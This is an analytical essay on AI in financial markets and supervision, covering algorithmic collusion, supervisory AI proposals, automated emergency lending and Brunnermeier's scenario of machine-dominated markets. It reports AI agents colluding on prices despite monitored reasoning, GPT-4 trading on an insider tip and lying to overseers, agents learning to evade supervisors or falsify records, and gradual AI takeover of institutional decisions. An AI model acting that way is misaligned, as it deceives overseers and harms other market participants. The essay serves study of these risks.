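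The Q-learning investors settled on a sharp cutoff, all leaving below it and all staying above it. The LLM investors had identical instructions but disagreed about what the others would do, so some left and others stayed. They agreed more when each received a slightly different private signal about the fund's assets.

When the fund had some risk of default, the Q-learning investors withdrew too often, for much the same reason that Dou and colleagues' programs avoid large orders. After a few bad outcomes from staying in the fund, they estimated the value of staying too low and did not stay often enough to correct the estimate. The LLM investors calculated the average return and were largely unaffected.

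The game is about withdrawing money, so it gives only indirect evidence about collusion between traders. LLM agents have colluded in other simulations. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes GPT-4 agents that quickly raised prices above the competitive level when they set prices for competing firms. Small changes in the wording of their instructions raised or lowered the prices. Monitoring such agents' written reasoning is not enough to catch collusion, because in another experiment even the model whose written reasoning was most faithful kept prices too high.

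### What simulated markets leave out

Dou and colleagues' programs are given the asset's exact value, face the same rival throughout and trade in a market whose basic conditions never change. Their strategies took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to stabilise. At one trade a second around the clock, that is between about eight months and almost 1,600 years. Real markets change much faster, and a newcomer could profit by trading more aggressively than programs that hold back.

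Trading firms can shorten the wait by training their programs in simulated markets, as hedge funds often do. But a firm's simulator relies on the firm's guess at how rivals behave, whereas Dou and colleagues' programs learned against each other. It is unclear whether programs trained separately by different firms would fall into the same pattern when they trade with each other. The researchers call their study a proof of concept, and it leaves out bubbles and crashes. According to the survey of trading agents, few studies have observed such agents trading together in a live market.

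The results are therefore good evidence that collusion can arise without communication, but they do not show how common it is. That would be hard to measure from real trading records, because nobody knows an asset's true value when it is traded, and an extra 10 percent of profit could also come from skill.

### Laws that look for intent

In Sarao's case, a person had chosen the strategy. The Justice Department, in an announcement reprinted by Mondo Visione, described spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Traders constantly cancel orders for honest reasons, so the crime depends on what the trader intended. Sarao admitted using his program to defraud the market.

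Antitrust law has a similar requirement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, applies to agreements, and investigators look for messages or other signs of a common plan. Dou and colleagues' programs would leave no such evidence. The programs' engineers could truthfully testify that they had set each one to maximise its own profit. The economist Raghuram Rajan asks, "Whom do you hold responsible?" in his *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*.

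Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, since the word means a secret agreement and the researchers themselves rule out any agreement or intent. He has a point about the word, especially for the second mechanism, in which neither program responds to the other. Dou and colleagues concede that some economists would not count that mechanism as collusion, but the label does not change how much other investors lose.

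Regulators have continued to pursue more familiar conduct. In 2025 India's securities regulator barred the American trading firm Jane Street from its markets over alleged manipulation of a share index. The firm denied the allegation, and the regulator let it return within weeks, after it deposited the disputed profits. The regulator attributed the strategy in that case to the firm. No regulator appears to have brought a public case over collusion that trading programs learned on their own.

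### Rules that do not depend on reading the program

Brunnermeier suggests making firms liable for outcomes and reversing the burden of proof, so that a firm would have to show its program does not collude. This would give firms a reason to test their programs before using them. But a court would still need to know what the competitive price would have been, which it could only estimate in a real market. A firm could also face penalties for ordinary caution, because even competing traders limit their orders to avoid moving the price.

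One possible form of proof is the forced-order test. A firm could run its program in a simulator, make a rival trade more aggressively and record whether the program retaliates. The test would catch a price-trigger strategy but would clear a program that trades less aggressively because of a learning error. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), a study of programs that carry out large trades, argues that such tests help distinguish collusion from merely high profits.

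Brunnermeier also proposes frequent batch auctions. Most exchanges match each order as it arrives. A batch auction collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and executes them all at one price. This makes it harder for colluding traders to see which of them has deviated, and it slows retaliation. But Dou and colleagues' market already works much like a batch auction, since the market maker adds up the orders and sets a single price, and their programs learned to collude from that price alone. Batch auctions would probably have to be combined with Brunnermeier's other suggestions of random auction times and less detailed public data.

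Hiding information could also backfire. Collusion disappeared in the quiet market when the programs could no longer remember the last price, which supports providing less detailed data. But a reform that made profits more random could push programs from the first mechanism into the second. Dou and colleagues give a similar warning about limiting the memory or complexity of trading programs.

Another proposal is to require firms to use different kinds of models. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that traders who use the same model may make the same mistakes, so their errors no longer cancel out. However, only some kinds of difference help. In experiments with LLM agents that set prices, giving them different degrees of patience cut their mark-up over the competitive price from 22 to 10 percent, but mixing larger and smaller models did not stop them from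 colluding. Greater diversity may also make markets harder to predict, as Anand and colleagues found with LLM investors.

Rajan is in less of a hurry and thinks new policies need more experience and debate. He points to existing safeguards that work without anyone understanding a trader's methods, such as capital requirements, collateral and limits on size and borrowing. These reduce the damage when a trader fails, but they would not stop two well-funded programs from each buying 3,500 units instead of 4,000.

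## The proposal to give financial supervisors their own AI

American regulators needed almost five months to explain the flash crash, which lasted about half an hour. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada expect AI to widen this difference in speed across the financial system. They want supervisors to have their own AI and would let some of it act in a crisis before any official has decided.

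Supporters of the proposal argue that a bank gains an advantage by using AI to manage its risks or its cash, so its rivals have to follow, and supervisors can do little to slow them down. Supervisors still rely mostly on PDF reports, database dumps, inspections and conversations, according to Danielsson's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A bank's software can write those reports while it searches for the cheapest way around the rules. If a rule limits how much the bank may borrow to buy shares, the software may find a derivative contract that brings the same gains and losses but counts for less under the rule.

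Danielsson and Uthemann also think that punishment will become much less effective. They cite an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip. It traded on the tip and lied about it to its overseers. Prison and lost bonuses do not deter software, so the supervisor has to control the bank while the bank tries to control its software. A fine still costs the bank money, though, which gives its managers a reason to test the software they install.

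*On AI and Financial Stability* (2024), a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, similarly argues that people may soon be unable to step in quickly enough to protect the financial system, and that only public AI could then offset the risks from private AI.

### Six criteria for a regulatory task

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, propose six criteria for judging whether a task suits AI. They rate several tasks, including these two:

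| Criterion | Checking routine compliance | Handling the failure of a large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Data: is there enough to learn from? | Ample | Rare |
| Mutability: do the rules change in response to events? | Hardly at all | Completely |
| Objectives: can anyone state them clearly? | Clear | Complex |
| Authority: how many bodies must agree? | One | Several |
| Responsibility: is it clear who is to blame? | Mostly | Often not |
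| Consequences: how bad is a mistake? | Small | Severe |

Compliance suits AI because a supervisor has years of past decisions to train a program on, the rules rarely change from one decision to the next, and a bank can ask the supervisor to correct a mistake.

Deciding whether to rescue a large bank meets none of the conditions that make a task suitable for AI. Governments may change the law overnight, as Switzerland did when Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023. Ministers usually take charge, because only they have the legitimacy to move large sums of public money. Officials from several bodies share information they had kept to themselves and work out their objective as they talk, so nobody could have specified it for a program beforehand.

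A program with an incomplete objective can do strange things. In the 1980s, the AI system EURISKO beat its human opponents in a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships, which kept the rest of the fleet manoeuvrable. A human admiral would know not to do this without being told. A program told to keep the banking system stable at the lowest cost might find an equally unwelcome solution.

The ratings are judgements, and Danielsson and Uthemann give no rule for combining them. The high marks for compliance also need a qualification that Danielsson makes in his later slides. A public rulebook that seldom changes is an unusually good target for the banks' AI too. German banks reported default estimates that were too low even though supervisors had approved their models, and better software could help banks do this more skilfully. A supervisor's program would therefore be checking reports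 from bank programs that had learned what it accepts.

### Why crises teach software so little

In the data that Danielsson and Uthemann use, a typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis once every 43 years. Suppose that a program raises the alarm in 90 percent of crisis years and 10 percent of quiet ones. A period of 430 years would include about 10 crisis years and 420 quiet ones, so the program would raise about 9 correct alarms and 42 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in five would be correct, and officials who acted on all of them would often restrict lending unnecessarily.

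Adding data from other countries is of limited help, because many of their crisis years belong to the same few episodes. Those episodes also differ in their details, although banks always get into trouble by borrowing too much, rushing for cash and distrusting one another. Supervisors fix the weakness that caused the last crisis, so the next one tends to start where they are not looking. Danielsson and Uthemann say that in 2008 the decisive data on mortgage securities were scattered among bodies that often could not legally combine them, and that people recognised their importance only afterwards.

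They may be too pessimistic on this last point, since Cordell and colleagues traced the contents of mortgage CDOs with data that any large investor could have bought. But someone would still have had to choose CDOs from thousands of possible dangers, and a program that flagged every odd pattern would have hidden the important one among many others.

The 2023 paper underrates the advantage large language models gain from being trained on accounts of centuries of crises, including inventive solutions such as Sweden's separation of good bank assets from bad ones in 1992. But no model, however capable, could learn from these accounts how today's ministers, central bankers and bank executives will react under extreme pressure. Much of what happens in a crisis depends on those reactions, which the people themselves probably can't predict.

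### How AI might take over "by stealth"

Danielsson and Uthemann nevertheless expect authorities to use AI for such decisions. A program starts with dull, repetitive work. It is cheaper than staff and makes fewer mistakes, so managers give it something harder. Danielsson and Uthemann compare this to the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) calls the result wrong-way risk, meaning that people trust the program most when it has the least knowledge.

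A bank supervisor might first use a program to check reports for errors. Later the program ranks banks by risk, and managers send inspectors to the riskiest. After a few years, inspectors have hardly visited the banks ranked safest. When a crisis comes, the program offers two options, one sensible and one disastrous, and nobody in the room knows enough to suggest a third. Officials still sign the decision, but by then they may be unable to switch the program off because other work depends on it.

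Some of the spread is hidden. Danielsson's *AI and financial stability* (2025) notes that employees use chatbots without permission and that an organisation cannot entirely prevent this.

Danielsson and Uthemann's 2023 prediction of an AI takeover fits banks better than it fits their supervisors. Banks lose money if they fall behind, but supervisors have no competitors, and procurement rules and old habits slow them down. In his August 2026 slides, Danielsson complains that the authorities are adopting AI too slowly to catch up with the private sector, so the takeover has not gone far inside the authorities yet.

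### Two banks and one shock

The second part of their argument concerns crises. A bank tries to make money on perhaps 999 days out of a thousand and to survive on the remaining one, when it has to choose between staying and running. If it stays, it keeps lending and holds on to its assets or even buys more, and if it runs, it sells what it can and calls in its loans. Danielsson (2024), in work with Uthemann, uses a game-theoretic model to study how AI changes this choice.

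A simple example with two banks shows the logic. After a shock, each bank's loss in millions of dollars depends on what both of them do:

| | The other bank stays | The other bank runs |
|---|---|---|
| This bank stays | 0 | 10 |
| This bank runs | 3 | 6 |

If both banks stay, neither loses anything, but a bank that stays while the other dumps its bonds loses the most. Let *p* be the probability that the other bank runs. Staying costs 10*p* on average and running costs 3 + 3*p*, so running is better when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Both staying and both running are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each bank expects the other to do.

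After a smaller shock, a bank that stays might lose only 4 if the other runs. Staying is then better whatever the other bank does. Nervous bankers may misjudge the shock and sell anyway, but programs with good information would identify it as small and stay. They might even buy, and the shock would fade.

After the larger shock, good information can make things worse. If both programs estimate *p* at 50 percent, both run and each loses 6. The first to sell also gets a better price than the second, so neither waits. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while the slower Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that when programs make the decisions, crises that once unfolded over days or weeks will unfold in minutes or hours.

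Shared software adds to the danger. When banks make their own estimates of *p*, some will put it below 43 percent, and those banks may buy what the others sell. If they all use one supplier's model, they are more likely to reach the same answer at the same moment. Markets would be calmer on most days and crash harder on a few. A central bank that watched only the calm days might conclude that AI had made the system safer.

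Each bank's decision also depends on how it expects the central bank to respond. Suppose that when one bank stays and the other runs, an emergency loan that arrives in time cuts the staying bank's loss from 10 to 3. With a 60 percent chance of timely help, its average loss is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8, which is less than the 6 it would lose by running too. Each bank therefore stays whatever it expects the other to do. If crises speed up and the chance of timely help falls to 20 percent, the average loss rises to 8.6, and a bank runs once it puts *p* above 54 percent. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore argue that an authority that looks unprepared makes a crisis more likely.

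The model shows that this can happen, but not how often real programs would do it. Programs that sold as prices fell contributed to the crash of October 1987, which gives the model some support. Anand and colleagues' simulations of investors give mixed evidence, since the simple learning programs moved together but the language models often did not.

### AI built by the authorities

The first remedy is for supervisors to build or buy AI themselves. They could train it on their rulebooks, past decisions and confidential trading records. It could search the rules for contradictions, or simulate how banks would try to get around a new rule. Officials would decide what to do with the results. The authority could stop using the system as long as its staff still knew how to work without it.

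Supervisors would have difficulty finding a suitable AI. Danielsson thinks few authorities can afford to build systems in house that match the banks'. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, protect confidential data. They are less capable than commercial models, though only months behind the best. But a commercial supplier may be abroad and may see sensitive data. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), which Danielsson co-directs, recommends working with suppliers in the authority's own country. The Bank of Korea already runs its own platform on a domestic model, but many countries have no domestic supplier.

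A supplier can also refuse to provide its model. In 2026, American institutions had access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, but their European counterparts did not. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* attributes the difference to a commercial decision by Anthropic. If a supervisor depends on such a model, the company that supplies it is one more party that can stop the supervisor's work.

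A supervisor that uses the same model as the banks is likely to miss the same dangers. Suppose each model misses a certain kind of danger 10 percent of the time. If the bank and the supervisor use models whose mistakes are independent, both miss it 1 percent of the time. If they use the same model, the figure could be close to 10 percent, and the supervisor may take the bank's agreement as confirmation. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that supervisors use different systems from the banks and consult several suppliers on important questions. But models from different companies are trained on much the same data, so their mistakes will not be fully independent.

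### Training together without sharing data

Money launderers and large banks operate across borders, while the law often forbids supervisors to share records. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest federated learning, which works in rounds:

1. Each authority receives a copy of the same neural network.
2. It trains its copy on its own confidential records.
3. It sends back only the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output.
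4. A coordinator combines the weights and sends out the improved network for the next round.

Each authority decides what data to use and can leave at any time, but someone must coordinate them. An authority that disagrees with the common model can stop using it but cannot easily correct it. If the model makes a mistake, no participant can trace the error through the others' records.

Computer scientists have sometimes reconstructed training examples from the updates that participants exchange, so the Systemic Risk Centre goes too far in claiming that there is practically no way to work back from the weights to individual records. Authorities would need extra protection, such as adding random noise. Federated training also doesn't add up exposures. A shared model could learn what dangerous lending looks like in ten countries, but nobody in 2007 could have used it alone to find out how many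 mortgage securities the world's banks held in total.

### Direct links between official and private AI

Under the third remedy, the supervisor's AI would question the banks' AI directly. It might ask three banks what they would do if a bond fell by 5 percent. Suppose each would sell $2 billion, and each sale would lower the price by another percentage point. The supervisor's AI then asks about a fall of 8 percent, and one bank answers that it would sell everything. The supervisor has now found a feedback loop that no bank could have discovered alone, without requiring the banks to hand over their data.

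The Bank of England ran a similar exercise with people in its system-wide exploratory scenario of 2024, in which financial firms could adjust their strategies as a simulated crisis developed. With AI, a supervisor could run such an exercise every day.

Links would also give supervisors an alternative to asking for explanations, because a supervisor could find out when a program would sell even if it could not learn why. In 2023 Danielsson and Uthemann called it essential that AI be able to explain its reasoning. By 2025 Danielsson had changed his emphasis, and his column *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* says authorities should stop demanding explainable models from banks.

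Banks would still make their own decisions, and the supervisor would need its ordinary powers to stop them. The main weakness is that a program may behave differently in a test than when money is at stake. A bank has a reason to train it to give reassuring answers, much as it would adjust a portfolio to pass a stress test. Even an accurate answer may be out of date after the next retraining. Supervisors would have to compare the answers with what the programs did in past market falls, but large falls are rare.

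### Emergency loans without a meeting

The last remedy delegates the most because it automates emergency lending. When banks run short of cash in a crisis, central banks lend to them, usually after officials have discussed it. Danielsson and Uthemann want facilities that instead release cash as soon as market indicators reach a preset level. A report published by the ESRB (2025), the EU body that monitors system-wide risks, also proposes adjusting central banks' liquidity facilities and improving circuit breakers.

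In the simpler of two versions, officials choose the trigger, the terms and the eligible borrowers in advance, and a computer opens the facility. In the other, the central bank's AI monitors the market, tests possible responses through its links to the banks' AI and carries out the best one, either alone or while an official watches. The second version fits poorly with the paper's own criteria, under which deciding how to act in a crisis is the kind of task least suitable for AI. The simpler version leaves that decision to people, who make it in advance while markets are calm.

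Officials might still want a way to stop the loans, for example if a data error set off the trigger. Danielsson and Uthemann worry that waiting for a human could make a run more likely. But in the two-bank example, staying is the better choice as long as the chance of timely help is above 57 percent. Banks would therefore still have reason to stay if officials had a stop button they rarely used, but they might not if officials had to approve every loan, because approval could come too late.

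Traders could also exploit the trigger. Suppose the facility opens when a bond has fallen from $100 to $90, and the price then recovers to $94 because banks no longer need to sell. With the price at $91, a fund that owns 12 million of the bonds sells 2 million at an average of $90.50, which pushes the price to $90 and opens the facility. The fund loses $1 million on the sale, but its remaining 10 million bonds gain $30 million. The central bank could instead base the trigger on an average price over several hours, but then the help might arrive after the crisis.

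Danielsson's partial answer is that traders who know the central bank will step in at $90 have no reason to coordinate on a strategy that pays only if the price falls to $70. A known trigger therefore discourages attempts to cause a deep crash, though it may encourage traders to push the price down slightly when it is already close to the trigger.

Moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the losses, is harder to remove. A bank that can count on a loan has less reason to keep a reserve of cash. Danielsson and Uthemann would have the central bank require collateral and lend less than it is worth. If the central bank lends $80 against bonds worth $100, it loses money only if the borrower fails and the bonds have fallen by more than 20 percent. This protects the central bank but does little to make the borrower more careful. It also doesn't show whether the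 borrower is only short of cash or already insolvent, which officials would normally try to find out before lending.

Danielsson makes the best argument for setting the trigger far from ordinary prices. In his lecture slides *The global financial system in 2026* (2026), he compares financial rescues to the old American policy of fighting every forest fire. Without small fires to burn it off, undergrowth built up until a fire came that nobody could put out. He thinks the protection of all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 suggests that the authorities have chosen to fight every crisis. An automatic facility that opened after each moderate fall in prices would do the same thing faster.

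### What supervisors use today

The supervisory systems in use are much more modest. The ECB supervises the euro area's largest banks together with national authorities, and by 2024 they had built 14 applications and platforms in three years for more than 3,500 users, according to PostTrade 360's *Harnessing AI to make better human supervisors*. The consultancy iason describes several of the tools:

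| Tool | What supervisors use it for |
|---|---|
| Agora | Questioning a central store of supervisory data in ordinary language |
| Athena | Searching and summarising documents |
| Delphi | Spotting early signs of risk in market and social media data |
| Medusa | Managing the findings of supervisory work |
| Heimdall | Helping to assess whether people are fit to run a bank |
| Navi | Drawing diagrams of complicated ownership |

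These tools are advisory. The ECB (2025) says that it uses them to focus resources on the areas that matter most, while its supervisory teams exercise judgement. Heimdall comes closest to making a decision about a particular person, but it too only supports the assessment.

There is little evidence of how well the tools work. *AI Principles*, on the blog ecbwatch, credits the ECB with serious investment but reports that banks privately complain about mistakes, glitchy interfaces and slow decisions. Counting the supervisors who have access to a tool doesn't measure whether it helps them find more problems.

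The most relevant test is of SPOT, an ECB indicator that uses language models to judge from news coverage how likely and how severe various threats to financial stability are. According to Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks*, SPOT showed elevated risk before several major geopolitical and economic disruptions. That is encouraging, but this record does not show how often it did so when no disruption followed. The language models may also have been trained on text about past disruptions, the same problem that complicates the simulated FOMC's record. The ECB says such tools should complement human expertise and stress tests.

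In the United States, financial regulators told the Government Accountability Office in 2025 that they used AI for tasks such as finding reporting errors and possible violations. Staff used its output in making decisions but did not rely on it alone. The Bank of England's 2024 exercise relied on people at the participating firms. None of these systems decides a supervisory case without a human, and no central bank is known to have let AI release emergency loans.

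## Brunnermeier's scenario of markets that machines understand better than people do

Markus Brunnermeier doubts that it would be enough for supervisors to answer fast private AI with AI of their own, as Danielsson and Uthemann want. In the scenario he presented at Jackson Hole, AI traders can predict central bankers, but central bankers cannot predict the traders even with AI's help. He calls the scenario speculative and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh its dangers, but he describes the worst case so that central banks can prepare for it.

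The slides for his talk quote a new forecast by Harari: "Within a decade, no human on the planet will understand the financial system." Brunnermeier does not make this prediction. His paper starts with what it would mean to understand a financial system.

### What counts as understanding

In Brunnermeier's definition, people understand something only in relation to a question. They need a model whose answer would not change if they added more correct detail. In symbols, a model M is good enough if

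|a(M, i) − a(M′, i)| ≤ ε

for every correct, more detailed model M′ and every intervention i that the question covers. Here a is the answer and ε is the error that the person asking can tolerate.

Suppose a central bank wants to know, to within half a percentage point, what inflation will be next year if it raises its interest rate by a quarter point. Its model gives 3.0 percent and a more detailed one gives 3.2, which is close enough. The bank then asks what inflation would be if it let a program set the rate. Its model still gives 3.0 percent, but one that includes firms' reactions to the program gives 4.5. The bank did not understand this second question because its model ignored what Lucas pointed out in the 1970s, that people change their behavior when policy changes. Even if many models agree, they can't prove that the bank understands a question, because a single better model could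 still show that it doesn't.

Two people share an understanding if each can follow the other's categories and causal claims. Two bond traders may disagree about what the Fed will do next, but both know what a rate rise is and why it would move bond prices. Economists normally assume that people share at least this much understanding. People who lack facts can then ask questions, hire auditors and write contracts.

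Understanding is asymmetric when one side understands how the other will respond, while the other side's best model of the first keeps making wrong predictions. Brunnermeier's example is a 2016 match at Go, a board game about surrounding territory, between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Korean champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, professional commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, but it helped the program win. The asymmetry disappeared once players had worked out the logic of the move. Opacity alone does not create this asymmetry. A program that trades erratically may baffle everyone without understanding anything, and when two AI traders cannot predict each other, neither understands the other better.

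Go is an unusually favourable setting for a machine, because the rules never change and a program can practise against itself without limit. Brunnermeier accepts that people have private, local and unwritten knowledge that is missing from training data. The claim that AI traders will predict central banks better than today's investors is still mostly untested. He cites the simulated FOMC as a tool that could help AI traders, but it has not yet been shown to beat futures prices.

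### Why aspirin is safe and a trading agent may not be

Nobody understands the whole financial system today either. Brunnermeier argues that a society can still understand it collectively, as long as at least one person understands each part and the others have good reason to trust that person. That trust requires institutions that can judge the experts' work and detect and punish serious failures. A depositor doesn't need to know how to value a bank's loans if auditors do and courts can hold the auditors liable.

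By Brunnermeier's definition, society can understand a thing well enough without knowing how it works, as it did with aspirin. Companies sold aspirin from 1899, but no scientist explained its mechanism until 1971. By then doctors had seven decades of observations and statistics, and the explanation did not change how they prescribed it.

This reasoning fails for an AI trading agent, which, unlike aspirin, changes each time its owner retrains it. Its good record may also depend on conditions that have lasted throughout its training. In Brunnermeier's example, a program trained on decades of falling interest rates might learn simply to own long-term bonds, which had always paid off, and keep owning them when rates rise. Regulators also cannot list everything an agent might do, because more capable agents find new things to do.

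The most serious difference from aspirin is that an agent can react to its own trial. It can learn which transactions attract a supervisor's attention and avoid them, or produce false records. Good test results are then weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

The danger depends on how much a financial product adapts to the people who watch it, and many barely adapt. Brunnermeier groups a broad index fund with aspirin because a regulator can approve each once and expect it to stay the same.

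### Prices that are harder to interpret

Investors use prices to work out what other people know. Suppose a share rises from $100 to $104 without any public news. If experience shows that informed traders usually push the price halfway to what they think the share is worth, an observer can infer that they value it at $108. Now suppose AI traders do most of the buying. They may have pushed the price halfway, or only a quarter of the way, in which case they value the share at $116. They may also have no information about the company and be reacting to one another. The observer can't tell from the price which explanation is right.

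Central banks have the same problem, because they read bond yields for signs of what investors expect. It also worsens Warsh's hall of mirrors, in which the Fed and the markets look to each other for guidance. The Fed needs to know how traders interpret what it says before it can subtract its own influence from market prices.

Some evidence suggests that prices may already be losing information about the more distant future. At the Atlanta Fed's May conference, Thierry Foucault described research with Olivier Dessaint and Laurent Frésard on the forecasts of American share analysts. Over a long period, forecasts of the next year's earnings got better, while forecasts for two to four years ahead got worse. The three economists connect this with new data sources that are mostly informative about the near future. Foucault also worries that fast programs copy what they can infer from other people's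 trades, so that careful research into a company pays less. Neither effect requires programs that nobody can understand, so this evidence supports Brunnermeier's conclusion more than his explanation of it.

If prices become less informative, the problem could partly correct itself. Someone who buys an index fund relies on other people's research, and as prices become less reliable, doing one's own research should become more profitable. But a researcher who finds an undervalued share makes money only if the price eventually reflects its value.

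### Why people might stop buying when prices fall

Markets recover from sudden falls because somebody decides the price is too low and buys. Suppose a bond drops from $100 to $95, and a trader knows from experience that a large fund is selling to repay its customers. She thinks the price has an 80 percent chance of returning to $100 and a 20 percent chance of falling to $90, so buying would gain her $3 on average. If AI traders caused the fall and she has no idea why, she might put the chances at 50 percent each. Her average gain would then be zero, and she would have no reason to take the risk.

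If many traders make this calculation, prices keep falling when buyers would once have stepped in. Short-term traders have another reason to stay out, since even an obviously cheap bond can get cheaper before they have to sell. Brunnermeier also expects less sophisticated investors to withdraw from markets where they feel outmatched, leaving fewer people to buy the next time prices drop.

### How traders could make a rate rise too dangerous

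A central bank usually wants traders to predict its decisions. If they expect it to raise rates, long-term rates rise at once and the bank may hardly need to act. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, compared this to a goal by the footballer Diego Maradona, who ran almost straight while defenders moved to where they expected him to turn.

But predictability also helps anyone who wants to exploit the central bank. Brunnermeier worries most about financial dominance, in which a central bank keeps interest rates too low because raising them would cause a financial crisis. He thinks large traders could create this situation on purpose.

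Suppose ten funds together own $100 billion of government bonds, which they bought with $10 billion of their own capital and $90 billion of overnight loans. Inflation is too high, and the central bank ought to raise its rate by one percentage point. That would lower the bonds' price by about 5 percent, and the funds would survive the loss of about $5 billion. Now suppose they pay out $6 billion of their capital to their owners and borrow that amount instead. The same rate rise would wipe out their remaining $4 billion, and their lenders would dump the bonds.

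| | Funds keep $10 billion of capital | Funds keep $4 billion of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Funds' loss if the rate rises | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Damage to the economy if the rate rises | None | $50 billion |
| Damage to the economy if it does not | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Central bank's better choice | Raise the rate | Leave it alone |

The funds profit from this. If the bonds yield 4.5 percent and the loans cost 3.5 percent, funds with $10 billion of capital earn 13.5 percent a year on it while the rate is unchanged, and funds with $4 billion earn 28.5 percent. The central bank could try a smaller rise of three-quarters of a point, but the funds would lose $3.75 billion of their $4 billion. The last quarter point would wipe out the remaining $250 million.

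A fund that tried this alone would fail. The other buyers could absorb its $10 billion of bonds, so the central bank would go ahead and raise its rate. Each fund would therefore take the risk only if it expected the others to do the same. In simulations, trading programs have learned to collude without communicating, but they needed at least 20 million rounds of practice, and the FOMC usually meets eight times a year. Programs that can reason about the central bank's choices, as language models can, might not need that practice.

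Central banks have faced such pressure without AI. Brunnermeier points to 2008 and to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when the authorities stepped in to help. He thinks AI would make a deliberate trap harder to recognise, because each position could look harmless alone. Officials would understand the purpose of the positions only afterwards, as the commentators did with move 37.

Clear guidance from the central bank can reduce the capital needed to build the trap. A fund that wants to survive one rate move needs $1.25 of capital for every $100 of these bonds if the bank never moves its rate by more than a quarter point at a time, and $5 if a full-point move is possible.

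A capital requirement would prevent this particular trap. Funds that had to keep $6 billion of capital would still have $1 billion after the rise, whatever their software was designed to do. Brunnermeier agrees that the threat works only when the system is fragile. But risk tends to move from banks to firms that regulators know less about.

### Separate markets and the off switch

Brunnermeier proposes splitting markets into a fast venue for AI traders and a slow, simple one for everyone else. If the AI traders malfunction, people can keep trading in the slow venue. He compares the split to the watertight compartments of a ship. The drawback on ordinary days is that buyers and sellers are harder to match in two small markets than in one large one.

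Prices in the two venues would be hard to keep separate. Suppose a bond costs $100 in both and falls to $80 in the fast one. Anyone with access to both can buy at $80 and sell at $100 until the two prices meet, which spreads the crash to the slow venue. Regulators could forbid such trades, but traders in the slow venue would still see the $80 price and wonder what information was behind it. They could also get advice from a program and type in the orders themselves. Brunnermeier expects many such "AI-centaurs", half human and half machine, but does not explain how a venue would keep them out.

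The slow venue is also meant to make it possible to switch the programs off. Brunnermeier thinks a kill switch for AI trading would be largely an illusion today. A program might buy $1 billion of bonds and be about to sell futures to hedge against a fall in their price. If a regulator stops it between the two steps, its owner is left with an unhedged $1 billion position. Thousands of firms would be in similar trouble at once, just as the programs that normally buy from them stopped trading.

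Essential trades could move to a separate venue. But a venue that normally handles 5 percent of all trading might suddenly have to handle twenty times its usual volume, so it would probably serve only the most urgent trades rather than replace the main market. It would also keep some people in practice at trading without AI, which may be its main benefit.

### Blunt rules and deliberate chance

For thirty years, central banks and regulators have made their rules more detailed and their communication more open. Brunnermeier wants them to consider reversing both trends if the scenario comes about. Because a detailed rule gives a cleverer opponent more places to look for a gap, he favours simple, strict rules, such as a flat limit on borrowing. He relies on work by the economist Gabriel Carroll, who asked how an employer should pay a worker without knowing everything the worker could do. Carroll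 found that the pay scheme with the best guaranteed result is a fixed share of output, which needs no knowledge of the worker's options.

Blunt rules treat good and bad risks alike, and Brunnermeier calls them a retreat. He also rejects letting the authorities' own AI write complicated rules, because the public could not understand them.

A blunt rule for the central bank itself is harder to believe. If the bank could convince traders that it will raise rates whatever happens to the funds, nobody would profit from building the trap. But once the funds have $4 billion of capital, keeping that promise does $50 billion of damage, while breaking it does $15 billion. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example has the same problem. Brunnermeier says that promises not to bail out markets lack credibility, so a blunt rule is more useful for limiting what traders can borrow than for constraining the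 central bank.

Central banks have also used "constructive ambiguity", staying vague about whom they would rescue so that nobody counts on a rescue. Brunnermeier expects AI to end this by finding the pattern in officials' past decisions and even in the Fed chair's facial expressions. The only ambiguity left would be true randomness, such as a lottery with published odds.

The earlier example of an emergency lending facility shows how difficult the odds are to set. The fund there spent $1 million to trigger the facility and gained $30 million on its other 10 million bonds. Suppose the facility now opens only with probability *p*, and otherwise those bonds stay a dollar cheaper, which costs the fund $10 million. Its average profit in millions is

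30p − 10(1 − p) − 1 = 40p − 11

The attack is unprofitable if *p* is below 27.5 percent. But in the example of two banks deciding whether to run, each would be sure to stay only if the chance of timely help was above 57 percent, so no single probability would both deter the fund and reassure the banks.

Randomising the trigger price may work better. If the central bank secretly draws a price between $80 and $90, the fund cannot know how far it would have to push the price down, and the banks still know that help will arrive by $80. But help will usually come later than it does now.

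People need clarity even if AI traders exploit it. Brunnermeier mentions the option of holding two press conferences, one with a story for people and one with data for machines, but concedes that this would only partly help. The AI traders would presumably follow both.

### Signing for a decision that nobody can explain

A firm or regulator can require a person's approval before a program does something large. Brunnermeier warns that a program that rarely needs approval will act unchecked when it matters most. But if it requests approval constantly, people will approve everything without looking, which he calls "YOLO mode", after "you only live once".

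Even with a well-chosen threshold, the person who has to approve a trade may be unable to judge it. Suppose a bank's program proposes selling $2 billion of bonds in the next ten minutes, and a risk manager has to approve the sale. She can see the amount but can't find out why the program proposed it. She is liable if she approves the sale and it goes wrong, but her approval adds no control because she can't tell a good request from a bad one.

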